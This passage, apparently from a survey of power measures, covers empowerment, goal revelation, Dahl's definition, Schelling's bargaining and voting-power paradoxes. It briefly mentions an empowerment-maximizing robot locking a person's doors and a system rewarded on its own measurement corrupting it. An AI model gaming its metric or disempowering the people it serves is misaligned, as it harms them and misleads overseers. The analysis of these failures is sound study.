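Heitzig and Potham count the peak as an advantage, since an AI system using their measure would not overwhelm people with options. But at ζ = 2 and any fairly large β, a person given the best menu by this measure makes the wrong choice almost half the time. The system could also restrict people too much if it underestimates them. For someone it models with β = 1, it would offer only two options.

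The result also depends on the kind of mistake. In another model that Heitzig and Potham use, called ε-greedy, the person slips with a fixed probability ε, however long the menu is. With ε = 0.1, the person still picks the intended option at least 90 percent of the time from a menu of 1,000, and individual power rises with every added option. This model may be more accurate for a traveller who knows the name of the station they want and is choosing from an alphabetical list. The Boltzmann model fits better if each added option makes confusion more likely.

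Whether a new option can hurt an agent depends on whether the agent can ignore it. Xu and colleagues require that an observer always be able to ignore a piece of information, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. A chooser who can ignore new options is protected in the same way, but a Boltzmann chooser is not, because it gives every option some probability. This is a reason to require option monotonicity only for agents that can ignore options they don't want.

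People who make mistakes can also gain from an extra step that would only delay a perfect agent. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person orders a robot to do A or B and makes a mistake 10 percent of the time. The robot can ask the person to confirm the order and start again if the answers don't match. With γ = 0.99, one confirmation raises the person's capability for each goal from 0.891 to 0.964. For someone who never makes mistakes, the same confirmation would lower capability from 0.99 to 0.98.

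### Bargainers who give up options

Losing an option can help even an agent that reasons perfectly, if other people respond to the loss. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this, so won't believe the buyer who claims a limit of $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale, the buyer gets the house for that price.

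The buyer has given up every profitable deal between $16,000 and $20,000 and can now get a price that was unavailable before. Schelling writes that freedom in bargaining "may be freedom to capitulate". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005) credits Schelling with showing that a party can strengthen its position by "overtly worsening its own options".

This case is a reason to limit option monotonicity to comparisons in which other people's behaviour stays the same. If the seller asked for $19,000 whatever the buyer did, the bet's only effect would be to lose the buyer a deal worth $1,000 to them. All the formulas can reflect the bet's advantage if the modeller makes the seller's behaviour depend on the bet.

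Some bargainers benefit from limits they didn't choose, so the unrestricted requirement still fails if the ability to make the bet counts as an extra option. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorizes an agent to pay up to $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. The agent has fewer options than one with full authority, but gets a better price if the seller knows about the limit.

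An agent can also empower another by giving up some of its own options. Heitzig and Potham prove that a robot maximizing human power does at least as well by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway. A person who knows how the robot will act can plan accordingly.

A bargainer gains from a commitment only if it is visible and irrevocable. Schelling notes that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Both sides also risk committing themselves. If they negotiate by letter, and the buyer signs a binding offer at $16,000 and the seller signs one at $19,000 before either receives the other's, there is no sale.

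## Power that is held and power that is used

A buyer who could make a binding bet has that option even when they don't use it. A measure of power should therefore give a situation the same score whatever the agent does there. Using power can reduce it, as when someone spends their savings, but this lowers the score of the later situation without changing the score of the earlier one.

*Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) gives the example of John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill still had this power even if he refused to use it.

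### What Dahl's definition measures

Political scientists have often criticized Robert Dahl's definition of power for ignoring the distinction between holding power and using it. *The Concept of Power* (1957) says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". By this definition, a policeman who sends traffic down a side street has power over the drivers, but a bystander who orders them to keep to the right does not, because they would have done that anyway.

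Dahl turned this into a formula. If w is something A might do and x is B's response, the amount of power is

M = P(x, given that A does w) − P(x, given that A does not do w)

In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the professor doesn't change that chance, so M is 0 for that method. A threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 percent, so M is 0.98.

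Peter Morriss argues in *Power* that power is best understood as a kind of ability, and that it is a fallacy to equate power with its exercise. Someone who can swim still has that ability while sitting at a desk.

This charge doesn't fit Dahl's formula well. M compares what Jones would do under a threat with what he would do without one, and it is 0.98 even if the professor never makes the threat. The charge fits better when researchers estimate M from what people have actually done. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by influence, but nobody had recorded what the senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves. Dahl saw that this method would misjudge a "chameleon", a senator who guesses how the majority will vote and always votes with it. The Senate passes everything this senator votes for and nothing they vote against, so the estimated difference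 in probability is 1, the highest possible score, even though the senator has no influence.

Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, defends Dahl on similar grounds. The most influential critics objected that a measure in Dahl's later study of New Haven, based on who successfully proposed or vetoed policies, missed people who could keep a proposal from coming up. Baldwin replies that this is a fault in one of the study's six working measures, and that Dahl's 1957 concept covers such cases.

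### Asking what would happen

Goal-based measures meet the requirement because they are counterfactual. Attainable utility and capability both describe how well an agent would do if it pursued a given goal. Abizadeh tests whether someone has the power to obtain an outcome in much the same way, by asking whether it would come about if they favoured it.

Suppose two commuters have each taken the train to town A every day for thirty years. The first commuter's station also has a train to town B, while the second's has no other train. Their travel records are identical, but the first has a POWER of 2/3 and the second 1/2. Their empowerment also differs, at 1 bit for the first and 0 bits for the second. Like POWER, empowerment is counterfactual, because it is calculated as if the commuter chose trains at random, in the proportions that give the highest value.

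Individual power is hard to measure because it requires a model of the person's behaviour for every goal on the list, and no record shows what people would do in pursuit of goals they don't have. POWER doesn't need this model because it is calculated by assuming the person follows the best policy for each goal.

### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity that depends on how people really behave. An observer knows that a person has one of N goals, all equally likely, and watches the path the world takes through its states. Goal revelation is how much the observer learns, on average, about which goal the person was pursuing:

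Goal revelation = H(goal) − H(goal, once the path is known)

The measure can't exceed log₂ N bits, the observer's initial uncertainty about which of N goals the person has. It is 0 if the person behaves the same way whatever their goal is. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, it is at most 1 bit, however skilfully the person acts.

The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

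floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence generated ≤ empowerment

The floor comes from a guessing game. Suppose no path attains more than one goal, and the observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. The average success rate is at least 2^I/N, where I is individual power, because raising a capability to the exponent ζ never makes it larger. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how unsure an observer who guesses wrong with probability e can remain:

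remaining uncertainty ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(N − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The floor is log₂ N minus the limit, or 0 if e is worse than random guessing. With two goals and a person who succeeds nine times in ten, the limit is 0.469 bits at ζ = 1, so the path must reveal at least 0.531 bits. At ζ = 2, the same person's floor is 0.30 bits, because squaring the capabilities understates how often they succeed.

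The two trains that each went to the wrong town one time in ten give exactly 0.531 bits of revelation, so the floor can't be higher in general. If every miss instead leads to a separate failure outcome, revelation is 0.9 bits, because the observer is unsure only after a miss.

The second inequality holds because the goal can affect the path only through the person's actions, so the path can't carry more information about the goal than the actions put into it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure this input with directed information, which adds up what each new state shows about the actions so far. Ordinary mutual information would also count influence running the other way. If someone writes down the weather every day, the diary and the weather share information, although the diary has no effect on the weather.

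Revelation and influence are equal if the person follows a fixed plan for each goal, but they differ if the person acts partly at random. For example, someone who tosses a coin to choose between two routes to the same town generates 1 bit of influence that has nothing to do with their goal.

The last inequality holds because empowerment is the most influence that any way of choosing actions could generate, and the person's real behaviour is one of those ways. This requires letting the person react to events along the path, as the paper's whole-path version of empowerment does.

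Directed information counts only variation in what the person does, so "influence generated" is not quite a measure of power in use. If everyone knows that a traveller only ever wants town A, and the traveller gets there every time, the influence generated is 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that none of the four quantities is the amount of control a person exerted.

### Switches that do nothing useful

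High individual power guarantees some revelation, and revelation guarantees at least as much empowerment. Neither guarantee holds in reverse, so empowerment guarantees neither revelation nor high individual power.

To show this, the paper describes a person in a hall with doors to four rooms and a board of seven switches. Each room is a goal. The person has three steps, and a robot decides whether the doors or the switches will work.

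If the switches work, the person can flip any one of seven or wait, so they have eight distinguishable choices at each step. Over three steps, this gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. But the doors are then locked, so the person can't attain any goal. If the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one. This gives 13 possible paths, or 3.70 bits, and the person can attain any goal with certainty. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore lock the doors. Adding switches or steps can make the difference in empowerment between the two cases as large as one likes.

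This also happens under the original definition, which depends only on the final state, so counting whole paths isn't the cause. That definition gives the switches 6 bits (64 possible settings within three flips) and the doors 2.32 bits.

Individual power avoids the mistake only because the list of goals omits the switch settings. If every state is a goal, as in Heitzig and Potham's canonical family, the person can attain 64 states with the switches and 5 with the doors. Ignoring discounting, individual power is then 6 bits with the switches and 2.32 bits with the doors, so the robot locks the doors. The example is a good argument for measuring power over things people care about, but a goal-based formula doesn't specify what those things are.

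### An interface that gives the wrong result

The other counterexample starts with two goals, each of which a person attains 90 percent of the time, and a separate failure outcome for every miss. Someone then rewires the interface so that pursuing either goal produces the other. The observer, who knows about the swap, can still work out the person's goal just as well, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person's chance of attaining the goal falls from 0.9 to 0.

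| Interface | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Capability for each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, doors locked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Doors work, switches frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| Two goals, correct wiring | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.9 |
| Two goals, swapped wiring | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0 |

Dahl described a domestic version in 1957. A son would stay at home if his father said nothing, but whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn, he goes swimming. M is then −1, which Dahl calls negative power. The father's empowerment is 1 bit, the same as it would be with an obedient son.

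Dahl's father could learn to keep quiet when he wants his son at home, and the person with the rewired interface could learn to aim for the goal they don't want. Capability would then return to 0.9. The proof rules this out by assuming that the person goes on acting as before. POWER and the reachability score, which assume the best policy, don't change when someone swaps the wires. So the swap destroys power only until the person understands it. That can still be a serious loss if the interface is complicated or the wiring keeps changing.

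### How often the measures agree

Both counterexamples are designed to make the measures disagree. To test ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person made a single choice among eight actions, which led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, the person always picked the action most likely to attain it, and ζ was 1.

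The four quantities were in the predicted order in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and revelation 0.497 bits, with a guaranteed floor on revelation that averaged 0.274 bits. Influence equalled revelation because the person's behaviour had no randomness.

The paper then ranked the 50 states in each environment by each score and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half:

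| Scores compared | Rank correlation (τ) | Same state ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% of environments |
| Revelation and the floor | 0.62 | 41.8% of environments |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.58 | not reported |

Ranking states by the floor is the same as ranking them by individual power here, since one always rises with the other. A τ of 0.58 means that empowerment and individual power order about 79 percent of pairs the same way. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a best state only 2 percent of the time, so the agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The disagreements at the top were also mild. On average, the state with the highest floor had more revelation than 96 percent of the states in its environment.

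The agreement weakened as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The τ between empowerment and revelation fell from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

The design also favours agreement, as the paper points out. Every outcome is a goal, so the environments contain nothing like the useless switches. The person always picks the right action for each goal, so nothing like the swapped wiring can occur either. Useless switches or swapped wiring could each reduce agreement to zero. The figures are therefore weak evidence about real interfaces, which have many settings that nobody cares about.

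### Estimating power from records

Someone who wants to know whether people are losing power to a system already in use has records of what those people did. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second floor that needs only two figures from such records. P is the share of attempts that attain the goal the person was pursuing. K is the average number of goals an attempt attains, whether intended or not, so K/N is how often a randomly chosen goal would be attained. Then

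Goal revelation ≥ P × log₂( P / (K/N) ) + (1 − P) × log₂( (1 − P) / (1 − K/N) )

Suppose there are four goals and every attempt attains exactly one. If people get the one they want 90 percent of the time, the path reveals at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits. If they get it 25 percent of the time, no better than chance, the lower bound is 0. If they never get it, the lower bound rises to 0.42 bits, because a system that reliably withholds what people want also reveals something about what they wanted. Anyone using the formula therefore has to check that P is above K/N.

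The paper recommends using this floor for monitoring but warns against training a system to raise it, because a system rewarded on its own measurement has an incentive to corrupt it.

The records also have a more basic limitation. They cover only goals that people chose to pursue, whereas in the formula all N goals are equally likely. The records therefore contain little evidence of unused power. If a railway closes the line to town B, travellers soon stop asking for tickets there. The success rate recovers, and the later records don't show that the travellers have lost an option, which is the commuter problem again.

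### Whether power depends on other people

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes a group of friends ordering pizza. Each friend has absolute power over the order, because the others would accept any toppings that friend suggested. They never use this power, since they all like mushrooms and green peppers and order those. With eight possible pizzas, each friend has 3 bits of empowerment.

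It seems odd to call such meek people all-powerful. If one of them develops an allergy and starts to insist, the others lose power, although they themselves haven't changed. Every formula used here has this feature, because the modeller builds other people's behaviour into the transition probabilities.

Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will "despite resistance" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*), which would exclude the pizza case. But a measure that always assumed the greatest possible resistance would assign very little power to anyone. Dahl's policeman, for example, can redirect traffic only because drivers are disposed to obey. Abizadeh (2023) argues in *The Grammar of Social Power* that getting things done with other people's help is also a form of power, and defines social power as the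 capacity to bring about outcomes with some people's assistance and despite others' resistance.

Other people's dispositions also determine whether a member of a group has any power. In one of Abizadeh's cases, three assassins push a car off a cliff, though any two of them would be enough. If the other two are certain to push, the third can't change the result and so has 0 bits of empowerment over it. Abizadeh thinks this answer is wrong, because each of the three helped to cause the death, and blames Dahl's phrase "would not otherwise do" for encouraging it. If each of the others instead pushes with probability 1/2, the third raises the chance of death from 1/4 to 3/4 by pushing, and has 0.19 bits.

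Abizadeh's mafia godfather is a harder case for the formulas. His henchmen work out what he wants and do it without being asked. Suppose the police have cut him off from everyone, so that none of his actions has any effect. His empowerment is then 0. But if he might want either of two things, and his henchmen can always tell which, the outcome reveals 1 bit about his goal. The chain of inequalities fails here because it holds only when a person's goal affects the world solely through their own actions. Individual power can reflect the godfather's position, but only if the modeller lets the henchmen's behaviour vary with his wishes.

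One could reasonably object to counting any of this, because the friends' deference is highly specific to its setting. Menge argues in *The role of power in social explanation* that a general theory of power would have to identify a stable capacity that doesn't depend on a particular social setting. Menge considers force, resources and collective acceptance as possible foundations and finds that none of them provides such a capacity.

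One way to handle this is to calculate two scores, one with other people behaving as they really would and one with them resisting as hard as they can. If the friends settle disagreements by majority vote, each has 3 bits on the first score and 0 on the second. A friend who is paying for the pizza and can overrule everyone has 3 bits on both. The first score is better for predicting what will happen if somebody speaks up, and the second for judging how secure their position is.

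Deference can also decline with use. If one friend insisted on anchovies every week, the others would probably stop deferring. If the model's states include a record of past orders, this friend's score falls as the anchovy pizzas add up. Without that record, the score has to be the same every week.

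## Monotonicity tests for the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices

If the friends vote on their pizza, one friend's vote decides the outcome only when the others are divided. Voting power indices measure how often this happens. They don't take into account what the members want, so they measure only the power that the voting rules give each member.

In a weighted vote, each member has a fixed number of votes, and a proposal passes if the yes votes reach a quota. Shareholders' meetings, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund all vote this way. The usual notation lists the quota first, then each member's votes. Kaniovski and Kurz (2015), in *Representation-Compatible Power Indices*, use [51; 47, 46, 5, 2] to show that votes are a poor guide to power. Any two of the three largest members can pass a proposal, so the member with 5 votes has as much power as the one with 47. The member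 with 2 votes can never change a result and is called a dummy.

A swing for a voter is a coalition that wins with that voter and loses without them. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices both add up swings, but they weight them differently.

### Computing the indices

In the assembly [5; 3, 2, 2], with members A, B and C, the winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC. A has a swing in all three, B only in AB, and C only in AC.

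The absolute Banzhaf measure divides a voter's swings by the number of coalitions that include the voter, which is 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n members. Here that number is 4, so A scores 3/4 and the others 1/4 each. Each score is the probability that the voter decides the result if everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. Lionel Penrose published the measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965. The normalized version divides a voter's swings by the total for all voters, so the scores add up to 1. There are five swings in all, so A scores 3/5 and the others 1/5 each.

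The Shapley–Shubik index, from 1954, supposes that members join a coalition one at a time in random order. The member who brings it up to the quota is pivotal, and the index is the probability of being that member. A is pivotal in four of the six possible orders, all except the two in which A comes first. B is pivotal in the order ABC and C in the order ACB. In terms of swings, the index gives each swing in a coalition of s members a weight of

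(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!

| | A (3 votes) | B (2 votes) | C (2 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Absolute Banzhaf | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Normalized Banzhaf | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Braham and Steffen (2002), in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*, describe both indices as the probability of having a swing under different assumptions about the other voters. Suppose B and C each vote yes with probability p. A decides the result if at least one of them votes yes, so A's probability of having a swing is 1 − (1 − p)². Setting p to 1/2 gives the absolute Banzhaf score of 3/4. Averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley–Shubik score of 2/3. The Shapley–Shubik index therefore fits an assembly in which some proposals are popular with everyone and others with hardly anyone.

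The absolute Banzhaf measure is also Dahl's M applied to a vote. If the others toss coins, a proposal passes with probability 3/4 when A votes yes and 0 when A votes no, so M, the difference between the two, is 3/4. POWER and the undiscounted reachability score depend on the same difference. If it is β, and the two results have independent uniform rewards, a voter has a POWER of 1/2 + β/6 and a reachability score of 1 + β. Both rise with β, so they pass the same tests below as the absolute Banzhaf measure and fail the same ones.

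### Dominance, transfer and bloc

Felsenthal and Machover (1995), in *Postulates and Paradoxes of Relative Voting Power*, argued that most of the known paradoxes of voting power were hardly paradoxical, and that only three were serious. Each one violates one of these postulates:

- Dominance: if X can replace Y in any winning coalition without making it lose, X has at least as much power as Y. In a weighted vote, this means that a member with more votes never has less power.
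- Transfer: a member who gives votes to one colleague does not gain power, provided nobody else's votes change.
- Bloc: a member who takes over a colleague's votes does not lose power.

The Shapley–Shubik index and both versions of the Banzhaf index satisfy dominance because, when X dominates Y, each swing for Y has a matching swing for X in a coalition of the same size.

Two other indices fail monotonicity tests because they count only minimal winning coalitions, which lose if any member leaves. The Deegan–Packel index treats these coalitions as equally likely and divides the power in each equally among its members. The Public Good Index counts how many of these coalitions each voter belongs to and scales the counts to add up to 1.

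Holler and Napel give the example [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] in *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures*. The largest member can win with the member with 20 votes or with any two of the members with 15, and the four smaller members can win together. These are the five minimal winning coalitions. The member with 20 votes belongs to two of them, and each member with 15 belongs to three. The Public Good Index therefore gives 0.133 to the member with 20 votes and 0.2 to each member with 15. Their Deegan–Packel scores are 0.15 and 0.183, respectively. If all winning coalitions count, the member with 20 votes has five swings and each member with 15 has three.

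### How normalization causes two paradoxes

The normalized Banzhaf index fails the transfer and bloc postulates, but the absolute Banzhaf measure satisfies both. The table shows the largest member's scores before and after each change.

| Change | Normalized Banzhaf | Absolute Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one vote to the second-largest member: [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1] becomes [8; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1] | 0.474 → 0.500 | 0.563 → 0.500 | 0.550 → 0.500 |
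| Absorbs a one-vote member: [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] becomes [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1] | 0.478 → 0.472 | 0.516 → 0.531 | 0.524 → 0.533 |

Before the gift, the largest member can win with the second-largest or with all three small members. This gives the largest member 9 swings, the second-largest 7 and each small member 1, for a total of 19. After the gift, the two large members need each other to win, and the small members are dummies. The large members have 8 swings each, for a total of 16. The donor has lost a swing, but its share of the total has risen from 9/19 to 8/16 because the small members have lost all of theirs.

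In the other example, the largest member's absolute score rises from 33/64 to 34/64. But each remaining small member's score doubles from 1/64 to 2/64, because the agreement of four small members, rather than five, can now replace that of the second-largest member. The members' total score rises from 69/64 to 72/64, so the largest member's share falls from 33/69 to 34/72, even though it decides the result more often.

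Neither paradox can occur without normalization. A member with w votes decides the result when the others' yes votes are between 1 and w short of the quota. Suppose this member gives one vote to a colleague. If the colleague votes no, the donor can make up a shortfall of at most w − 1. If the colleague votes yes, proposals that were one vote short pass without the donor. The donor gains no new swing in either case.

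A member never loses a swing by taking over a colleague's votes either. If the member could decide the result when the colleague voted independently, they can still decide it when the colleague votes as they do. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005) prove both results in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes* for any probability distribution over the ways people might vote, so the results apply to the absolute Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index.

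Their proof treats a bloc as a change in the rules, with one member formally controlling both sets of votes. If a colleague instead keeps their vote but always copies the member, the member's chance of deciding the result can fall. Suppose three people decide by majority. With probability 9/16, members 1 and 3 vote yes and member 2 votes no, and each of the seven other combinations has a probability of 1/16. Member 1 decides the result 3/4 of the time. If member 2 starts copying member 1, this falls to 1/4, although member 1 now wins every vote, because a swing is defined with the other votes held fixed and so member 2's copying doesn't count towards member 1's measured power.

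The bloc postulate is weaker than the political scientist Steven Brams's initial expectation that a bloc should have at least as much power as its members had in total. Suppose three people must agree unanimously to pass a proposal, and two of them merge. Their combined Shapley–Shubik score falls from 2/3 to 1/2, because two vetoes have become one. Felsenthal and Machover don't count this as a serious paradox, since members of a bloc give up the freedom to vote separately.

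### New members

The paradox of new members occurs when an assembly admits someone new and an existing member gains power, even though that member's share of the votes falls. Luxembourg is the best-known case. In the original Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the others' yes votes came to exactly 11. All the others had even numbers of votes, so their total could never be 11, and Luxembourg was a dummy.

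Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973. The four largest countries then had 10 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 5 each, Denmark and Ireland 3 each, and Luxembourg 2. The quota was 41 of 58, almost the same fraction as before. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percent, but it now had a swing whenever the other members' votes in favor totaled 39 or 40. Five coalitions of the other members reach such a total, namely the four largest countries together and any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg's absolute Banzhaf score therefore rose from 0 to 5/256 (about 0.020), and its Shapley–Shubik score rose from 0 to about 0.010. Any index that assigns zero to dummies and a positive value to every other member shows the paradox here.

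The paradox also occurs in very small assemblies. *The Paradox of New Members* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2007) uses examples from Brams and Paul Affuso, who identified the paradox in 1976. If [5; 3, 2, 2], with members A, B and C, admits a member D with one vote and keeps its quota, then B, C and D together can pass proposals without A, who used to have a veto. B's score rises from 0.167 to 0.25 on Shapley–Shubik, from 0.2 to 0.25 on normalized Banzhaf, and from 0.25 to 0.375 on absolute Banzhaf.

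A general theorem explains why the paradox is so common. An index is monotonic if a member who keeps every swing and gains another always gains power. The absolute Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index are both monotonic. Suppose the members can split into two groups, neither of which can pass a proposal alone, and a newcomer gives one group a majority while leaving all the old majorities in place. Everyone in that group keeps their old swings and gains one in the new winning coalition, so any monotonic index must give them more power.

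In [5; 3, 2, 2], neither A alone nor B and C together can pass a proposal, but adding D gives B and C a majority. If an assembly can't be split into two groups, neither of which can pass a proposal, a newcomer can't create a new majority without allowing two separate groups to pass contradictory proposals. A monotonic index therefore shows the paradox in every assembly where a newcomer can create a new majority without allowing such contradictions.

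If the enlargement is also allowed to remove old majorities, the paradox can arise in any assembly that isn't a dictatorship. For example, any two members can pass a proposal in [4; 3, 2, 2], so each has a Shapley–Shubik score of 1/3. If D joins with one vote and the quota rises to 5, B and C can no longer win without help, and A's score rises to 5/12. The 1973 enlargement also removed an old majority, that of France, West Germany and Italy.

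Drouvelis and colleagues tested whether the paradox also appears in people's earnings. Participants divided 120 points by weighted vote, with one randomly chosen proposal put to the vote each round, for up to 20 rounds. In the equilibrium the researchers studied, adding the fourth member to [5; 3, 2, 2] raises B's expected payoff from 1 point to about 30, and changing [4; 3, 2, 2] to [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] raises A's expected payoff from 40 to about 45. In an experiment with 160 students, average earnings moved in the predicted direction in both cases. These results concern shares of a prize, not how often someone decides a vote.

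### Quarrels and redistributions

In the quarrelling paradox, two members gain power by refusing to vote together. In Brams's version, no coalition containing both can win. If B and C quarrel in [5; 3, 2, 2], only AB and AC can still win, and B's normalized Banzhaf score rises from 1/5 to 1/4. B's Shapley–Shubik score rises from 1/6 to 1/4 if we leave out the two orders in which B and C both join before A.

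B's absolute Banzhaf score stays at 1/4, because B's only swing was in AB. This measure can never show the paradox in Brams's version, since banning coalitions that contain both members can remove swings from them but can't add any. The Deegan–Packel index can show it, as in [11; 7, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1], where a quarrel between the two members with 4 votes raises each one's score from 0.233 to 0.25.

Brams's version also produces a strange rule in which A and B can pass a proposal together, but not if C supports it too. Laruelle and Valenciano instead model a quarrel by always counting C's vote as the opposite of B's. Exactly one of B and C then counts as a yes, so A decides every vote and B has no power. Laruelle and Valenciano prove that under this version, B's score can't rise on either the absolute Banzhaf measure or the Shapley–Shubik index.

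The paradox of redistribution occurs when a member loses votes but gains power, while the quota and total number of votes stay the same. In [5; 5, 2, 2], the largest member is a dictator and the others are dummies. Suppose the largest and third members each give one vote to the second, which makes the assembly [5; 4, 4, 1]. Any two members can now pass a proposal, so the third has half as many votes as before but has gone from no power to as much as anyone else. As with Luxembourg, every index that gives power to everyone except dummies must show this paradox.

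The example doesn't violate the transfer postulate, because there are two donors. If only the third member had given up a vote, the largest member would still have been a dictator. The third member gained because the largest also gave up a vote.

### Adding a veto or a second chamber

The Shapley–Shubik index passes the transfer and bloc tests but fails others, including the added-blocker postulate. This postulate applies when a new member with a veto joins and the rules otherwise stay the same. Since the veto applies equally to everyone's proposals, the ratio between any two existing members' scores should not change.

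*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) uses the assembly [3; 2, 1, 1], which has the same winning coalitions as [5; 3, 2, 2]. Adding a blocker to [3; 2, 1, 1] gives [8; 2, 1, 1, 5].

| Measure | A and B before | Ratio | A and B after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Banzhaf | 3/4 and 1/4 | 3 | 3/8 and 1/8 | 3 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 2/3 and 1/6 | 4 | 5/12 and 1/12 | 5 |

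Under the Banzhaf index, the blocker votes yes half the time, which halves everyone's chance of deciding the result. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, adding the blocker multiplies the weight of a swing by s/(n + 1), where s is the size of the old coalition and n is the old number of members. With n = 3, a swing therefore keeps 1/2 of its weight in a coalition of two and 3/4 in a coalition of three. B's only swing is in a coalition of two, while half of A's score comes from the coalition of all three.

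A blocker is the simplest second chamber. In a bicameral system, a proposal must pass two chambers that share no members. The strong form of the bicameral postulate requires the ratio between the scores of two members of the same chamber to be the same in that chamber alone as in the whole system. The weak form, which Laruelle and Valenciano use, requires only that the order of their scores stay the same. Shapley–Shubik fails both forms. Banzhaf satisfies both because adding the other chamber multiplies each member's chance of deciding the result by the probability that the other chamber passes the proposal.

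Suppose a proposal passes if the chair and deputy both support it, or if the secretary and at least six of ten ordinary members do. The chair has a Shapley–Shubik score of 0.232 and the secretary 0.186. If a president with a veto is added as a second chamber, the chair's score falls to 0.115 and the secretary's to 0.122. Their order reverses because the veto makes the index give relatively more weight to swings in large coalitions, and the secretary's swings all occur in large coalitions. The absolute Banzhaf scores halve, from 0.406 to 0.203 for the chair and from 0.283 to 0.141 for the secretary.

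This reversal can't happen between two members of a weighted vote, because the one with more votes still dominates the other after the second chamber joins, and Shapley–Shubik respects dominance. The Deegan–Packel index fails both forms of the bicameral postulate, as well as the added-blocker postulate. In Holler and Napel's example, adding a blocker changes the ratio between the two largest members' scores from 2 to 2.03.

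The absolute Banzhaf measure fails a different test. If k members each have a veto and can together pass any proposal, Abizadeh and Vetta require each of them to have at least 1/k of a dictator's power. When a proposal needs the votes of all ten members, each has a Shapley–Shubik score of 1/10, which meets the requirement. But a member decides the result only if the other nine all vote yes. If each of them is equally likely to vote yes or no, the member's absolute Banzhaf score is therefore 1/512. Normalized Banzhaf passes because it divides the total equally among the ten.

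Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, propose an alternative that also gives credit for partial contributions. In a 3–0 majority vote, nobody has a swing, since any one voter could have switched without changing the result. Their measure is based on the three 2–1 votes that would result if one person switched. Each yes voter would be decisive in two of these, so each scores 2/3 for the 3–0 vote. By the same reasoning, each of Abizadeh's three assassins gets some credit for the death.

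The recursive measure satisfies the dominance, transfer and bloc postulates and the test for shared vetoes. It also passes a version of the added-blocker test that compares only the power to get proposals passed when the new member can block them. But it is still subject to the paradoxes of new members and redistribution, because it assigns some power to everyone except dummies.

The table covers the Shapley–Shubik, Banzhaf, normalized Banzhaf, and Deegan–Packel indices. "Fails" means that an index violates the postulate in at least one assembly, which is not necessarily a reason to reject the index.

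| Postulate | Shapley–Shubik | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalized Banzhaf | Deegan–Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Transfer | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Bloc | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| No gain from a quarrel (Brams's version) | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Added blocker keeps ratios | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Second chamber keeps the order | fails | passes | passes | fails |
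| Fair minimum for members who share a veto | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| No gain when new members join | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| No gain from losing votes in a redistribution | fails | fails | fails | fails |

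## What a failed test shows about a voting power index

Each of these four indices fails at least three of the nine tests, so rejecting every index that fails a test would leave none of them. Some theorists have responded to a failure by blaming the index, others by blaming the test, and others by arguing that the word "power" covers two different concepts.

### Blaming the index

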